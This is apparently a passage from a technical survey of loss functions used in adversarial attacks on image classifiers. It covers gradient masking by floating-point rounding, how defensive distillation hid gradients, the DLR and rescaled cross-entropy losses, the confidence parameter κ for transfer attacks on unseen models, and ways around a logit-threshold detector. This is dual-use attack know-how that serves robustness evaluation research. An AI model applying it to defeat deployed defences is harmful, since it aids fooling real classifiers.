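The paper's main text includes no measurement of the instability and no comparison of models trained with and without smoothing. Its experiments compare MMA training as a whole with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, one MMA model had a robust accuracy of 47.18%, against 46.47% for a model trained with ordinary adversarial training at that budget. In an ℓ2 experiment, 20.4% of 500 training images were within 0.05 of the decision boundary after MMA training, compared with 37.8% after ordinary adversarial training. These results support MMA training but don't show how much the smoothing contributed.

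The instability also concerns the weights, not the input. In their robustness tests, Ding and colleagues ran half of the PGD attacks with a hinge on the logits and half with cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues found that the logit margin and cross-entropy worked about equally well in attacks on most models, with the margin slightly better in some cases.

### A corner is not a flat region

The hinge loss has zero gradient after the attack succeeds because it is flat there, not because it has a corner. Other losses have only one of these two features. The leaky hinge in this table has a corner but no flat region, since its slope is 1 for positive gaps and 0.1 for negative ones.

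| Loss | Corner at u = 0 | Gradient after success |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(0, u) | yes | none |
| Squared hinge, max(0, u)² | no | none |
| Leaky hinge, max(0.1u, u) | yes | constant |
| Plain gap, u | no | constant |
| Logistic, log(1 + e^u) | no | shrinks as u falls |

The corner is useful in a smallest-perturbation attack because it makes the hinge an exact penalty. In the linear example, the plain gap gives the objective ½s² + c(2 − s), which is smallest at s = c, so at c = 10 the perturbation is five times as long as necessary. The leaky hinge gives exactly s = 2 for every c from 2 to 20. Above 20, its remaining slope outweighs the distance term at the boundary and the minimum moves past it, which never happens with the ordinary hinge.

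## Why can an attack through cross-entropy lose its gradient, and do margin losses cure this?

Although cross-entropy is smooth, an untargeted attack that uses it can lose its gradient. When the model is very confident, the gradient is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The attack then never moves, and the model looks robust. A loss on the logit gap avoids this failure. On most robustly trained models, however, the cross-entropy gradient doesn't vanish, and the losses seem to differ mainly in how they weight the rival classes.

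### The gradient in the logits

The cross-entropy of the true class is −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j). The derivative of the last term with respect to z_i is e^(z_i)/Σ_j e^(z_j), which is p_i. The derivative of the whole loss is therefore

- p_y − 1 for the true class's logit
- p_i for every other logit

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is the sum of the logits' gradients, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. For the toy cat picture with logits 3, 2 and 0, the weights are −0.295, 0.259 and 0.035. An untargeted attacker maximises the loss, so a step lowers the cat logit and raises the other two. The weights on those two add up to 1 − p_y, and multiplying every logit by ten cuts this total from 0.295 to 0.000045.

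A targeted attacker minimises −log p_t, so the weight on the target's logit is p_t − 1. With "bird" as the target, this weight is −0.965, and multiplying the logits by ten makes it −1 to four decimal places. The weight therefore starts close to its maximum size of 1 even when the model is very confident in another class, and it shrinks only as p_t approaches 1.

With sign steps, the tiny weights of an untargeted attack do harm only through rounding.

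### Two rounding thresholds

The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is roughly 0.99999994. In a two-class model, the true class's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the true class's logit minus the other class's. This probability rounds to exactly 1 once u passes about 17 (16.6 or 17.3, depending on the order of the operations), and the computed weight on the true class's logit in the gradient is then zero.

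The rival's weight, which is about e^(−u), stays above zero at much larger gaps, because positive 32-bit numbers can be as small as 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives the gap at which the weight becomes zero as about 103.28 in 32-bit arithmetic, 16.64 in 16-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit.

| Gap u | Exact size of both weights | Computed weight, true class | Computed weight, rival |
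|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 110 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

Between the two thresholds, the attack still raises the rival's logit but no longer lowers the true class's. Suppose the true class is cat, with logit 20 + 2a, and the rival is dog, with logit b, where a and b are changes to two pixels. A sign step of 0.1 should lower a and raise b, which reduces the gap by 0.3. But the computed gradient for a is zero, so only b changes and the gap falls by 0.1. The limit of 10⁻⁸ that Ozbulak and colleagues give for single precision matches the first threshold, where adding a small number to 1 gives exactly 1 after rounding.

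Computing 1 − p_y as the sum of the other classes' probabilities, rather than by subtraction, removes the first threshold. The smoothed margin from MMA training, z_y − s, removes both thresholds because its gradient lacks the vanishing factor 1 − p_y.

### How defensive distillation hid the gradient

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation to make networks robust. The defender trains a first network with a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T, such as 100. That network then labels the training images with its probabilities, for example 80% "seven" and 20% "one". The defender trains a second network of the same size on these soft labels, again at temperature T. For predictions, the defender sets the temperature back to 1. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) explains that this makes the network more confident.

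The second network learns to produce logits about T times larger, because the softmax divides them by T throughout training. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute values of the logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100. At temperature 1, such large logits put nearly all the probability on one class, and most of the other probabilities round to zero in 32-bit floating point.

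In the original MNIST experiments on defensive distillation, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at temperature T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which uses a hinge on logits, always succeeded on networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100, and the temperature had no effect on the mean distance to the adversarial examples (a correlation of −0.05). Distillation may have done a little more than hide the gradient on CIFAR-10, where the mean distance for a random target was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the undistilled network, but perturbations of that size are still small.

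The attack of Szegedy and colleagues also failed on distilled networks, although it minimises the target's cross-entropy and should have started with a full-strength gradient. The likely reason is that the program computed p_t first, which rounds to zero, where neither the logarithm nor its derivative is usable. Differentiating −z_t + log Σ_j e^(z_j) directly gives the correct weight of −1 on z_t. Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack in two ways, by switching to the hinge on logits or by dividing the logits by T before the softmax.

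Attacks that use logits can still fail. Papernot and colleagues' attack changes a few pixels at a time, and one version chooses them from the gradients of the logits. It sums, with equal weight, the changes in the logits of all classes other than the target. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and another class's logit from −100 to −85, the attack rejects the pixel, although the other class's probability stays practically zero. Larger logits make this flaw worse. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) instead took the gradients of the softmax probabilities, after dividing the logits by T. This change and two smaller ones to the pixel selection raised the success rate on a distilled MNIST network from 0.45% to 96.4%. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images for an undistilled network, so the distilled one was no harder to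 fool.

The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step in the direction of the gradient's sign, still failed on distilled networks after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Large logits without distillation

A defense can hide the gradient even if the defender didn't intend it to. Croce and Hein studied a CIFAR-10 model from 2019, built by a method called neural level sets, that classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Every PGD variant they ran with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 78.94%, whatever the step size. They then divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which cannot change any prediction, and ran 100 iterations of PGD each time. With undivided logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing them was enough to make the attack far more effective.

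Yu and Xu plotted the gap between the two largest logits for the same model and found values in the thousands, beyond the limit of 103. Dividing a gap of 5,000 by 100 gives 50, which is still past the first threshold, but dividing it by 1,000 gives 5, where both weights are accurate.

The problem also affects undefended networks. Lee and Chandrakasan found that many images on which attacks failed had a cross-entropy below 10⁻⁸, and they tried several remedies on networks trained without regularisation. The best was to minimise the cross-entropy of the second most likely class instead of maximising that of the true class. This reduced robust accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10% on a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation (a standard rescaling inside the network), and from 7.94% to 4.10% on a network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. In both comparisons, the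 original attack had extra random starts so that the number of attempts was equal. Weight decay, which keeps the logits smaller, reduced the effect on another CIFAR-10 network from 0.87 to 0.19 percentage points.

### The scale also changes the direction

Small logits can also weaken a cross-entropy attack, though not through rounding. The scale of the logits determines how the gradient divides its weight among the rival classes. With logits ten times smaller, the cat picture's split between "dog" and "bird" changes from 88% and 12% to 55% and 45%, so nearly half the weight goes to a class that is far behind. With logits ten times larger, "dog" gets practically all the weight. Sign steps can't correct this change of direction.

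The best scale for the logits depends on the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) examined a defence that gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary. Multiplying its logits by 10 before the softmax cut its robust accuracy from the published 53.76% to 43.89%. The same factor weakened the attack on two other defences, raising measured accuracy from 46.73% to 52.61% for a model with ordinary adversarial training and from 46.79% to 68.63% for a model trained on milder adversarial examples.

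The most extreme model in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) has logits all so close to zero that its most confident prediction has a probability below 0.51. Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's automatic version of PGD, left the model with 52.33% robust accuracy when attacking with cross-entropy, 47.78% with the logit gap, and 21.33% with the DLR loss, which adjusts to the scale of the logits.

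### The logit gap and the DLR loss

The logit gap has a weight of 1 on the true class's logit and −1 on the largest rival's, at every confidence level. It contains no exponential, so no probability can underflow. Multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies its gradient by the same constant, which makes no difference to sign steps. Croce and Hein objected that an extreme rescaling could in principle still hide the gradient, and they designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to rule this out. In the attacker's convention, it is

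(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The numerator is the gap. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes both by the same factor. Two sets of logits with the same prediction show the effect:

| Loss | Logits 30, 10, 0 | Logits 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the first class | 0.000000002 | 0.170 |
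| Logit gap | 20 | 2 |
| DLR | 20/30 = 0.667 | 2/3 = 0.667 |

The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. At logits 3, 1 and 0, the derivatives of the DLR loss are 0.111, −0.333 and 0.222, so a step that minimises the loss gives most weight to raising the second logit, then to lowering the third, and least to lowering the first. Minimising the logit gap would weight the first two equally and ignore the third.

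The DLR loss also has zero gradient wherever the true class ranks third. For example, if the true class is cat and the logits are 0 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for bird, the gap is −3 and the denominator is 3, so the loss is −1. Raising the cat logit to 0.5 changes the gap to −2.5 and the denominator to 2.5, which leaves the loss at −1. An untargeted attack on one image has already succeeded by then, so the zero gradient does no harm.

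If the numerator were simply replaced with z_y − z_t for a targeted attack, the same cancellation could occur at the start, because the ratio would be a constant 1 whenever the true class ranks first and the target third. Croce and Hein avoided this by subtracting the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in the denominator. The targeted version therefore needs at least four classes, and the untargeted version needs at least three.

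### The comparison on 43 models

In 2020, Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 models from published defences against ℓ∞ attacks, using 100 iterations and five restarts. The table gives the average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the PGD setting that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD with momentum | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit gap | 50.42% | 49.46% |
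| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Four of the 43 models account for about four fifths of the average difference in robust accuracy between cross-entropy and the logit gap under Auto-PGD. On one of them, robust accuracy was 85.58% under cross-entropy and less than 0.2% under the logit gap. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was the strongest loss. Under PGD with momentum, it reduced robust accuracy to 44.81%, compared with 45.77% for the logit gap and 46.30% for DLR.

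DLR's advantage over the logit gap is narrower still and comes from three models, on which DLR lowered accuracy by about 14 to 27 points more. On the other 40, the logit gap gave the lower average accuracy, by about 0.4 points. On the neural level sets model, one of these 40, PGD with momentum left 40.21% accuracy with the logit gap and at best 44.45% with DLR. Croce and Hein recommended DLR because its failures are smaller, and that part of their case holds. In their per-model comparison, the logit gap was up to 21 points worse than DLR but never more than 5 points better. For ℓ2 attacks, they found only marginal differences between the losses.

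To avoid relying on one loss, their evaluation suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR on nine wrong classes, a smallest-perturbation attack and a gradient-free attack. It counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. The cross-entropy attack fell 89 points short of the best of the four on at least one model, while the targeted DLR attack was always less than 12 points short.

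Margin losses don't help against two kinds of defence. One is a model whose activation function makes its output jump as the input changes. Its robust accuracy was 32.34% under targeted DLR but 20.44% under the gradient-free attack, and 8.0% on 500 images when that attack had more queries and restarts. The other kind adds randomness to the model, and these defences were slightly easier to break with cross-entropy than with DLR. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the confidence in the true class, so the wrong prediction is more likely to remain after the next random draw.

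### Rescaling the logits before the softmax

An attacker can also keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits. Yu and Xu's MIFPE loss ("minimise the impact of floating-point errors") divides all the logits by the current gap between the two largest, treats that gap as a constant when differentiating, and then applies cross-entropy. Logits of 30, 10 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, as do logits of 3, 1 and 0. The weights are −0.371, 0.231 and 0.140 in both cases, while unscaled cross-entropy would give weights of about 10⁻⁹ in the first. Close to the boundary the divisor is small, so the third logit falls far behind the top two, which receive nearly all the weight.

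The next table shows their results for four CIFAR-10 models with 100 iterations of PGD. The last column gives the lowest robust accuracy known at the time, from combinations of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Logit gap | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
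| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Robustness library | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.25% |

Rescaled cross-entropy beat the other three losses on every model that Yu and Xu tested, including those where plain cross-entropy already beat the margin losses. They attribute the gain to smaller rounding errors, which they calculated to be lowest when the rescaled gap is about 1. For models such as TRADES, whose gaps stay below 10, their tests suggest another cause. Moving from 16-bit to 64-bit arithmetic greatly reduces rounding errors, but it left the robust accuracy measured with ordinary PGD almost unchanged. Rescaling also changes how weight is split among the rival classes, and that effect is the same at any precision. They also found that attacks grew stronger as more logits contributed to the gradient, which fits this explanation and counts against losses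 that use only two or three.

Jitter, the loss that Schwinn and colleagues propose, also rescales the logits, dividing them by the largest absolute value among them. On the model with tiny logits, this change alone reduced robust accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%. Replacing cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance between the softmax output and the correct label brought it to 18.13%, and adding random noise to the output, which pushes the attack towards different wrong classes, brought it to 7.54%. Jitter was the strongest of four losses on all 19 models, though on 15 of them it beat the next best by less than one percentage point. The rescaling removes the effect of scale, but not the effect of adding a constant to every logit. For example, adding 100 to logits of 3, 1 and 0 would change the rescaled values from 1, 0.33 and 0 to 1, 0.98 and 0.97.

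*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removes the scale one layer earlier. A network's last layer computes each logit by taking the dot product of a feature vector and that class's weight vector, then adding a constant. The attack replaces each logit with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which always lies between −1 and 1. Because the cosine leaves out the constant and the length of the weight vector, the class with the largest cosine may differ from the class that the model predicts, so the attacker still has to check the prediction.

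### Cross-entropy first, DLR afterwards

The losses fail on different models and weight the rival classes differently, so attackers have begun to combine them. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) changed the loss partway through Auto-PGD. The table gives the results for a CIFAR-100 model (small photographs in 100 classes) with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps.

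| Attack | Robust accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 44.06% | 213 |
| DLR first, then cross-entropy | 43.01% | 215 |
| DLR throughout | 39.59% | 216 |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR | 39.00% | 215 |
| The same, with extra starting steps | 38.94% | 215 |
| Targeted DLR | 38.81% | 1,241 |

Cross-entropy supplies only the gradient that Auto-PGD computes before its main loop, yet this closes most of the gap in strength between the untargeted attack and the targeted one, which takes nearly six times as long because it runs once for each of several wrong classes. Starting with cross-entropy and continuing with DLR beat DLR alone on all 12 models tested, while the reverse order was much weaker. Extra starting steps, which push the input away from the tenth most likely class until the choice of that class settles, improved the result further on all 12.

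Al-Najjar and Jelasity attribute the result to cross-entropy's strong initial gradients. But under an ℓ∞ budget Auto-PGD takes sign steps, which discard gradient magnitude, so strength alone can't be the reason. More likely, the first cross-entropy step helps because it draws on all 100 logits, before DLR concentrates on the top three. The benefit is largest for someone without the compute to run the targeted attack, since robust accuracy on the CIFAR-100 model stayed between 38.76% and 38.84% when they combined that attack with any of the five untargeted ones.

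MOS-Attack (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) treats the use of several losses as a multi-objective optimisation problem. The sum of cross-entropy and the logit gap, each signed to favour the attacker, is a simple example of how losses can make up for each other's weaknesses. On a model with logits of 30, 20 and 0, cross-entropy has a weight of 0.000045 in the gradient and the gap has a weight of 1, so the attack follows the gap and doesn't stall. With logits of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, cross-entropy has a total weight of about 0.62 and also directs the attack towards the third class. The balance between the two losses still depends on the scale of the logits, so an attacker who wants the same mixture on every model has to rescale the logits first.

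## How far past the decision boundary should a loss keep pushing?

An attacker who only needs to fool one known model can stop as soon as that model's prediction changes. If the altered input must also fool a different model, going further helps, because the two models have different decision boundaries. The loss controls how far the attack goes. The hinge loss stops pushing at the boundary, the logistic loss keeps pushing with a shrinking gradient, and the plain logit gap keeps pushing without limit.

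Suppose an attacker takes sign steps of 0.1 on the toy cat picture and may change each pixel by up to 0.5. After two steps the gap is −0.2 and the model outputs "dog". The hinge has no gradient there, so a hinge attack stops at −0.2. The plain gap still has a slope of 1, so an attack using it continues until both pixels reach the limit, where the gap is 1 − 6 × 0.5 = −2. The logistic loss's slope falls to 0.12 by that point, but sign steps don't depend on its size, so the logistic attack also ends at −2. With raw gradients it would slow down and might never reach −2.

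### The confidence parameter κ

Carlini and Wagner let the attacker choose the stopping point. Their attack uses the loss

max(u, −κ)

where κ (kappa) is zero or more. The loss equals the gap until the target class leads every other class by κ logits, and it is flat from there on. Adding the constant κ turns it into max(0, u + κ), so κ = 1 gives the training form of the hinge, with its buffer of 1. Carlini and Wagner call inputs made with a large κ high-confidence adversarial examples.

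In the earlier linear example, the gap starts at 2 and falls by one logit per unit of distance s. The attacker now minimises ½s² + c·max(2 − s, −κ), and the solution is s = min(c, 2 + κ). The table gives the distance for c ≥ 2 + κ and the target's probability in a two-class model.

| κ | Distance | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 22 | 0.999999998 |

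Each extra logit of confidence lengthens the perturbation by one unit and raises the smallest sufficient c by the same amount, because that c equals the perturbation's length. With κ = 5 and c = 3, the attack fools the model but stops with a lead of only 1 logit, short of the required 5, so the run must count as a failure in a search for c.

Some values of κ are impossible to reach. In the toy cat model, the two pixels start at 0.5 and must stay between 0 and 1, so "dog" can never lead by more than 2 logits, and an attack with κ = 3 cannot reach its target margin. The effect of κ also depends on the scale of the logits. If a defender multiplies every logit by 10, an attack with κ = 20 goes only as far past the boundary as an attack with κ = 2 did before.

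### Fooling a model the attacker cannot inspect

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model that the attacker did not use to make it. Transfer lets an attacker make an example on their own source model and then use it against a victim model whose weights they cannot see. Papers often call the source model a "surrogate model", a term unrelated to surrogate losses.

Suppose a victim model takes the same two pixels as input as the toy cat model, but its gap is 1.6 + 3a − 2b instead of 1 + 4a − 2b. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that fools the source model changes each pixel by 1/6. It leaves the victim's gap at 0.77, so the victim still outputs "cat". With κ = 1, the attacker changes each pixel by 1/3, which brings the victim's gap to −0.07 and fools both models.

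Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST with two networks, each trained on half of the training data. They raised κ from 0 to 40 on one network and ran the resulting images through the other. The transfer rate rose linearly until κ reached about 20 and then stayed near 100%. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, it took κ = 40 to reach 100%. They recommend testing any new defence by checking whether examples made on an ordinary model fool the defended one, since this works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

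Later studies support a larger κ on small networks, up to a point. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeated the test on a distilled MNIST network with 9,000 examples for each κ. Transfer was rare at small κ and peaked at κ = 50. Beyond that it fell for average and hardest targets, because the attacks had difficulty reaching such a large margin even on the undefended source network. *TREND* (2020) found that examples transfer poorly at κ = 0 and better at κ = 30. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) also found that higher confidence improves transfer in image forensics, where models detect manipulation.

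The results are weaker for large models. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that, across 18 image classifiers, raising κ improved the Carlini–Wagner attack's transfer only slightly and lowered its success on the source model. Iterative sign attacks transferred much better than Carlini–Wagner. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested commercial image-recognition services and concluded that κ neither predicts transfer well nor reliably increases it. Part of the problem was again that the attack produced fewer adversarial examples at large κ when the number of iterations was fixed.

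The difference is probably because κ controls only how far the attack moves, while the source model determines the direction. Carlini and Wagner's two MNIST networks had the same architecture and similar data, so moving in that direction probably reduced both networks' gaps. If the toy victim's gap were 1.6 + a − b, it would still be 0.6 with both pixels at their limits, so no κ would make the attack transfer.

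### Raising the target's logit without limit

Targeted transfer is harder than untargeted transfer because the victim model must predict one particular wrong class. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) proposed using the logit loss −z_t for targeted transfer, where z_t is the target class's logit. This loss doesn't depend on the other classes' logits. Its slope with respect to z_t stays at −1 however confident the model becomes, whereas the slope of cross-entropy approaches 0 as the target's probability approaches 1.

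The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet-like images and allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. Every attack used momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing of the image, which are standard aids to transfer. The source model was ResNet-50 and the victim was DenseNet-121. After 20 iterations, the most that earlier work had usually run, cross-entropy succeeded 26.9% of the time and the logit loss 29.3%. After 300 iterations, the rates were 42.6% and 72.5%.

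In a test on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, the logit loss also produced the target label for more images than cross-entropy did, 18 of 100 compared with 7. Each loss removed the true label from the service's answers for 51 images, so the extra push helped only when the attacker needed a particular class.

Lowering the logit loss does not guarantee that the misclassification constraint is met, because another class's logit can rise faster than the target's. This may explain an exception in the results, where cross-entropy succeeded more often than the logit loss (89.9% against 83.8%) when the target was already the model's second choice. For the least likely class, the logit loss succeeded more often (52.8% against 25.1%). Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, reran this experiment and found almost the same rates for the logit loss but much lower ones for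 cross-entropy, 77.4% for the second choice and 7.0% for the least likely class, so the exception may not be real.

### Logit calibration

Weng and colleagues tracked the logits during attacks on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the target class's lead over the other classes grew quickly and then levelled off, and further iterations lowered all the leading logits together. Under the logit loss, the lead kept growing. They concluded that cross-entropy saturates once the lead reaches about 10, because the target's probability is then close to 1 and little gradient remains.

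They therefore kept cross-entropy but shrank the logits first, which they call logit calibration. They tried three versions:

- Temperature: divide every logit by a constant T. If cross-entropy normally stalls at a lead of 10, it should stall at 50 when T = 5.
- Margin: divide by the current difference between the two largest logits, as in Yu and Xu's MIFPE loss. The rescaled lead is then always 1, so the target's probability can never exceed 0.731.
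- Angle: drop cross-entropy and maximise the cosine between the image's feature vector and the target class's weight vector.

The table gives targeted success rates after 300 iterations, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7% | 18.4% | 0.3% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 43.5% | 13.9% |
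| Temperature, T = 5 | 77.8% | 47.5% | 7.8% |
| Temperature, T = 10 | 77.0% | 49.3% | 11.7% |
| Margin | 76.5% | 47.2% | 14.5% |
| Angle | 77.2% | 47.8% | 0.5% |
| T = 5 and angle | 82.4% | 61.9% | 2.3% |

The best choice depends on the source model. The angle version was among the best on two sources and nearly useless on VGG-16, and only the margin version matched or beat the logit loss on all three. In some cases the source mattered more than the loss. With Inception-v3 as the source, no loss exceeded 6% in either study's main comparison of single source models. Calibration brought no gain on Google Cloud Vision, where the logit loss had 16 targeted successes, T = 5 had 15 and the margin version had 12.

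"Saturation" describes what happens well, but a shrinking gradient is probably not the whole cause. These attacks take sign steps, and the momentum formula that Zhao and colleagues give divides each gradient by its size before adding it to the total, so a smaller gradient does not by itself make the steps smaller. A lead of 10 is also well below the lead of about 17 at which 32-bit rounding starts to remove the gradient.

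The direction of the gradient offers a better explanation. Up to a scale factor, the cross-entropy gradient raises the target's logit with a weight of 1 and lowers the rivals' logits with weights that add up to 1. At T = 1, most of that weight falls on the few strongest rivals. At a very large T, it spreads evenly over ImageNet's 999 other classes. Weng and colleagues show that the rivals' contributions then almost cancel, because the classifier's weight vectors for all the classes add up to roughly zero. This leaves only the push on the target's logit, which is the gradient of the logit loss.

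Their measurements fit this account. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the success rate rose from 19.5% at T = 0.5 to 42.7% at T = 1 and 77.8% at T = 5, then fell to 72.3% at T = 100, close to the logit loss. Zhao and colleagues also tested the Carlini–Wagner loss with several values of κ and without κ, which leaves the plain logit gap, whose slope never shrinks. The logit loss beat every version by a large margin. Zhao and colleagues' own explanation is that suppressing the rival classes interferes with raising the target's logit.

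### Results since 2024

The optimal temperature differs between models, which is inconvenient for an attacker using a new source model. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), a follow-up to Weng and colleagues' work, addresses this with a Gaussian-based calibration that also outperformed the logit loss.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many attacks under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the source and 300 iterations. The average success rate over the 12 other models, five of them defended, was 11.2% for the logit loss and 11.0% for Weng and colleagues' calibration, which no longer had its earlier advantage. Clean Feature Mixup, which mixes features from ordinary images into the network's intermediate layers during the attack, averaged 32.4%.

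Wang and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the logits. Another feature-based method, which fine-tunes finished adversarial examples in a middle layer, averaged only 6.3%. All of these methods had success rates below 1% on four of the five defended models.

Other recent gains came from changing something besides the loss. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), which targets many regions of the image at once, averaged 41.3% in the same benchmark with the source included, against 14.8% for the logit loss. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs, and reports better targeted transfer than the logit loss or logit calibration. Its main comparison used a ResNet-50 source for the older attacks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

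### What the extra push costs

In a smallest-perturbation attack, higher confidence requires a larger perturbation. *TREND* found larger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances at κ = 30 than at κ = 0, and the forensics experiments found slightly larger distortion. In a fixed-budget attack, the budget caps the perturbation, but the attack may use more of that budget at higher confidence, and the noise can become more conspicuous. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), which attacks classifiers of aerial and satellite images, adds a smoothing penalty to the logit loss to stop long attacks from amplifying fine-grained noise.

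An unlimited loss can also outweigh other terms in the objective. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a reward for cosine similarity between the features of the whole image and those of a cropped part. This reward can't exceed 1, and it helped less when combined with the logit loss, which keeps growing.

The extreme logits can also make the attack detectable. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, attacked ResNet-50 and found that the target's probability reached 100% after a few iterations while its logit kept climbing. They used this to build a detector that flags any input whose logit is above a threshold for its class. The threshold is the upper quartile of the logits of correctly classified training images plus k times the interquartile range. With k = 3, the detector wrongly flagged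 at most 0.07% of genuine images on any data set. The smallest k that gave no false alarms ranged from 2.2 to 4.9, depending on the model.

They then took the range from zero to the highest logit an attack could reach and measured what share of it lay above the threshold. The share was 26% on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and between 75% and 89% on three ImageNet models. These figures are not detection rates, because an attack that stops just past the boundary would normally stay below the threshold.

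Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the detector can cap the logit. A moderate κ does something similar by capping the target's lead. The detector also uses the logits of the model it protects, whereas a transfer attack raises the logits of the source model. An input with an extreme logit on the source may have an ordinary one on the victim, a case Ozbulak and colleagues did not test.

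## Which loss suits an attack on many predictions at once?

When one change to the input has to flip many predictions, a loss that concentrates on predictions near the decision boundary works best. The usual cross-entropy attack gets most of its gradient from predictions that are already wrong. In one graph experiment, leaving those predictions out of the loss doubled the damage.

Three kinds of attack have this structure. A graph neural network assigns a class to every node of a graph, such as every paper in a citation network, and an attacker may add or remove a limited number of links. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel of an image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that should fool a model on many different images. In each case the attacker wants as many wrong predictions as possible, which is a sum of zero-one losses:

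maximise 1[u_1 < 0] + ... + 1[u_n < 0] within the budget

Here u_i is the gap of prediction i. If the attacker replaces each indicator with a loss φ, the gradient is the sum of φ′(u_i)∇u_i over all predictions. With a single prediction, sign steps discard the magnitude of φ′(u), so attacks with different losses follow the same path. The choice of loss matters when there are many predictions, because φ′(u_i) sets the weight of each ∇u_i in the sum.

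### Three predictions, one budget

The table gives the slope φ′ for three two-class predictions, with each one's share of the total in brackets. The first is borderline, with a gap of 0.5. The second is confident, with a gap of 4, and the budget is too small to flip it. The third is already wrong, with a gap of −6. The cross-entropy row is for an untargeted attack, which maximises the cross-entropy of the true class.

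| Loss | Borderline, u = 0.5 | Confident, u = 4 | Already wrong, u = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.378 (27%) | 0.018 (1%) | 0.998 (72%) |
| Hinge | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 0 (0%) |
| Logistic | 0.622 (39%) | 0.982 (61%) | 0.002 (0.2%) |
| Sigmoid | 0.235 (92%) | 0.018 (7%) | 0.002 (1%) |

Cross-entropy puts nearly three quarters of its weight on the prediction that is already misclassified. The hinge ignores that prediction but puts half its weight on the one too confident to flip within the budget. The logistic loss puts more than half there, and a squared hinge would be worse, at 89%. Only the sigmoid puts most of its weight on the prediction that the budget can flip.

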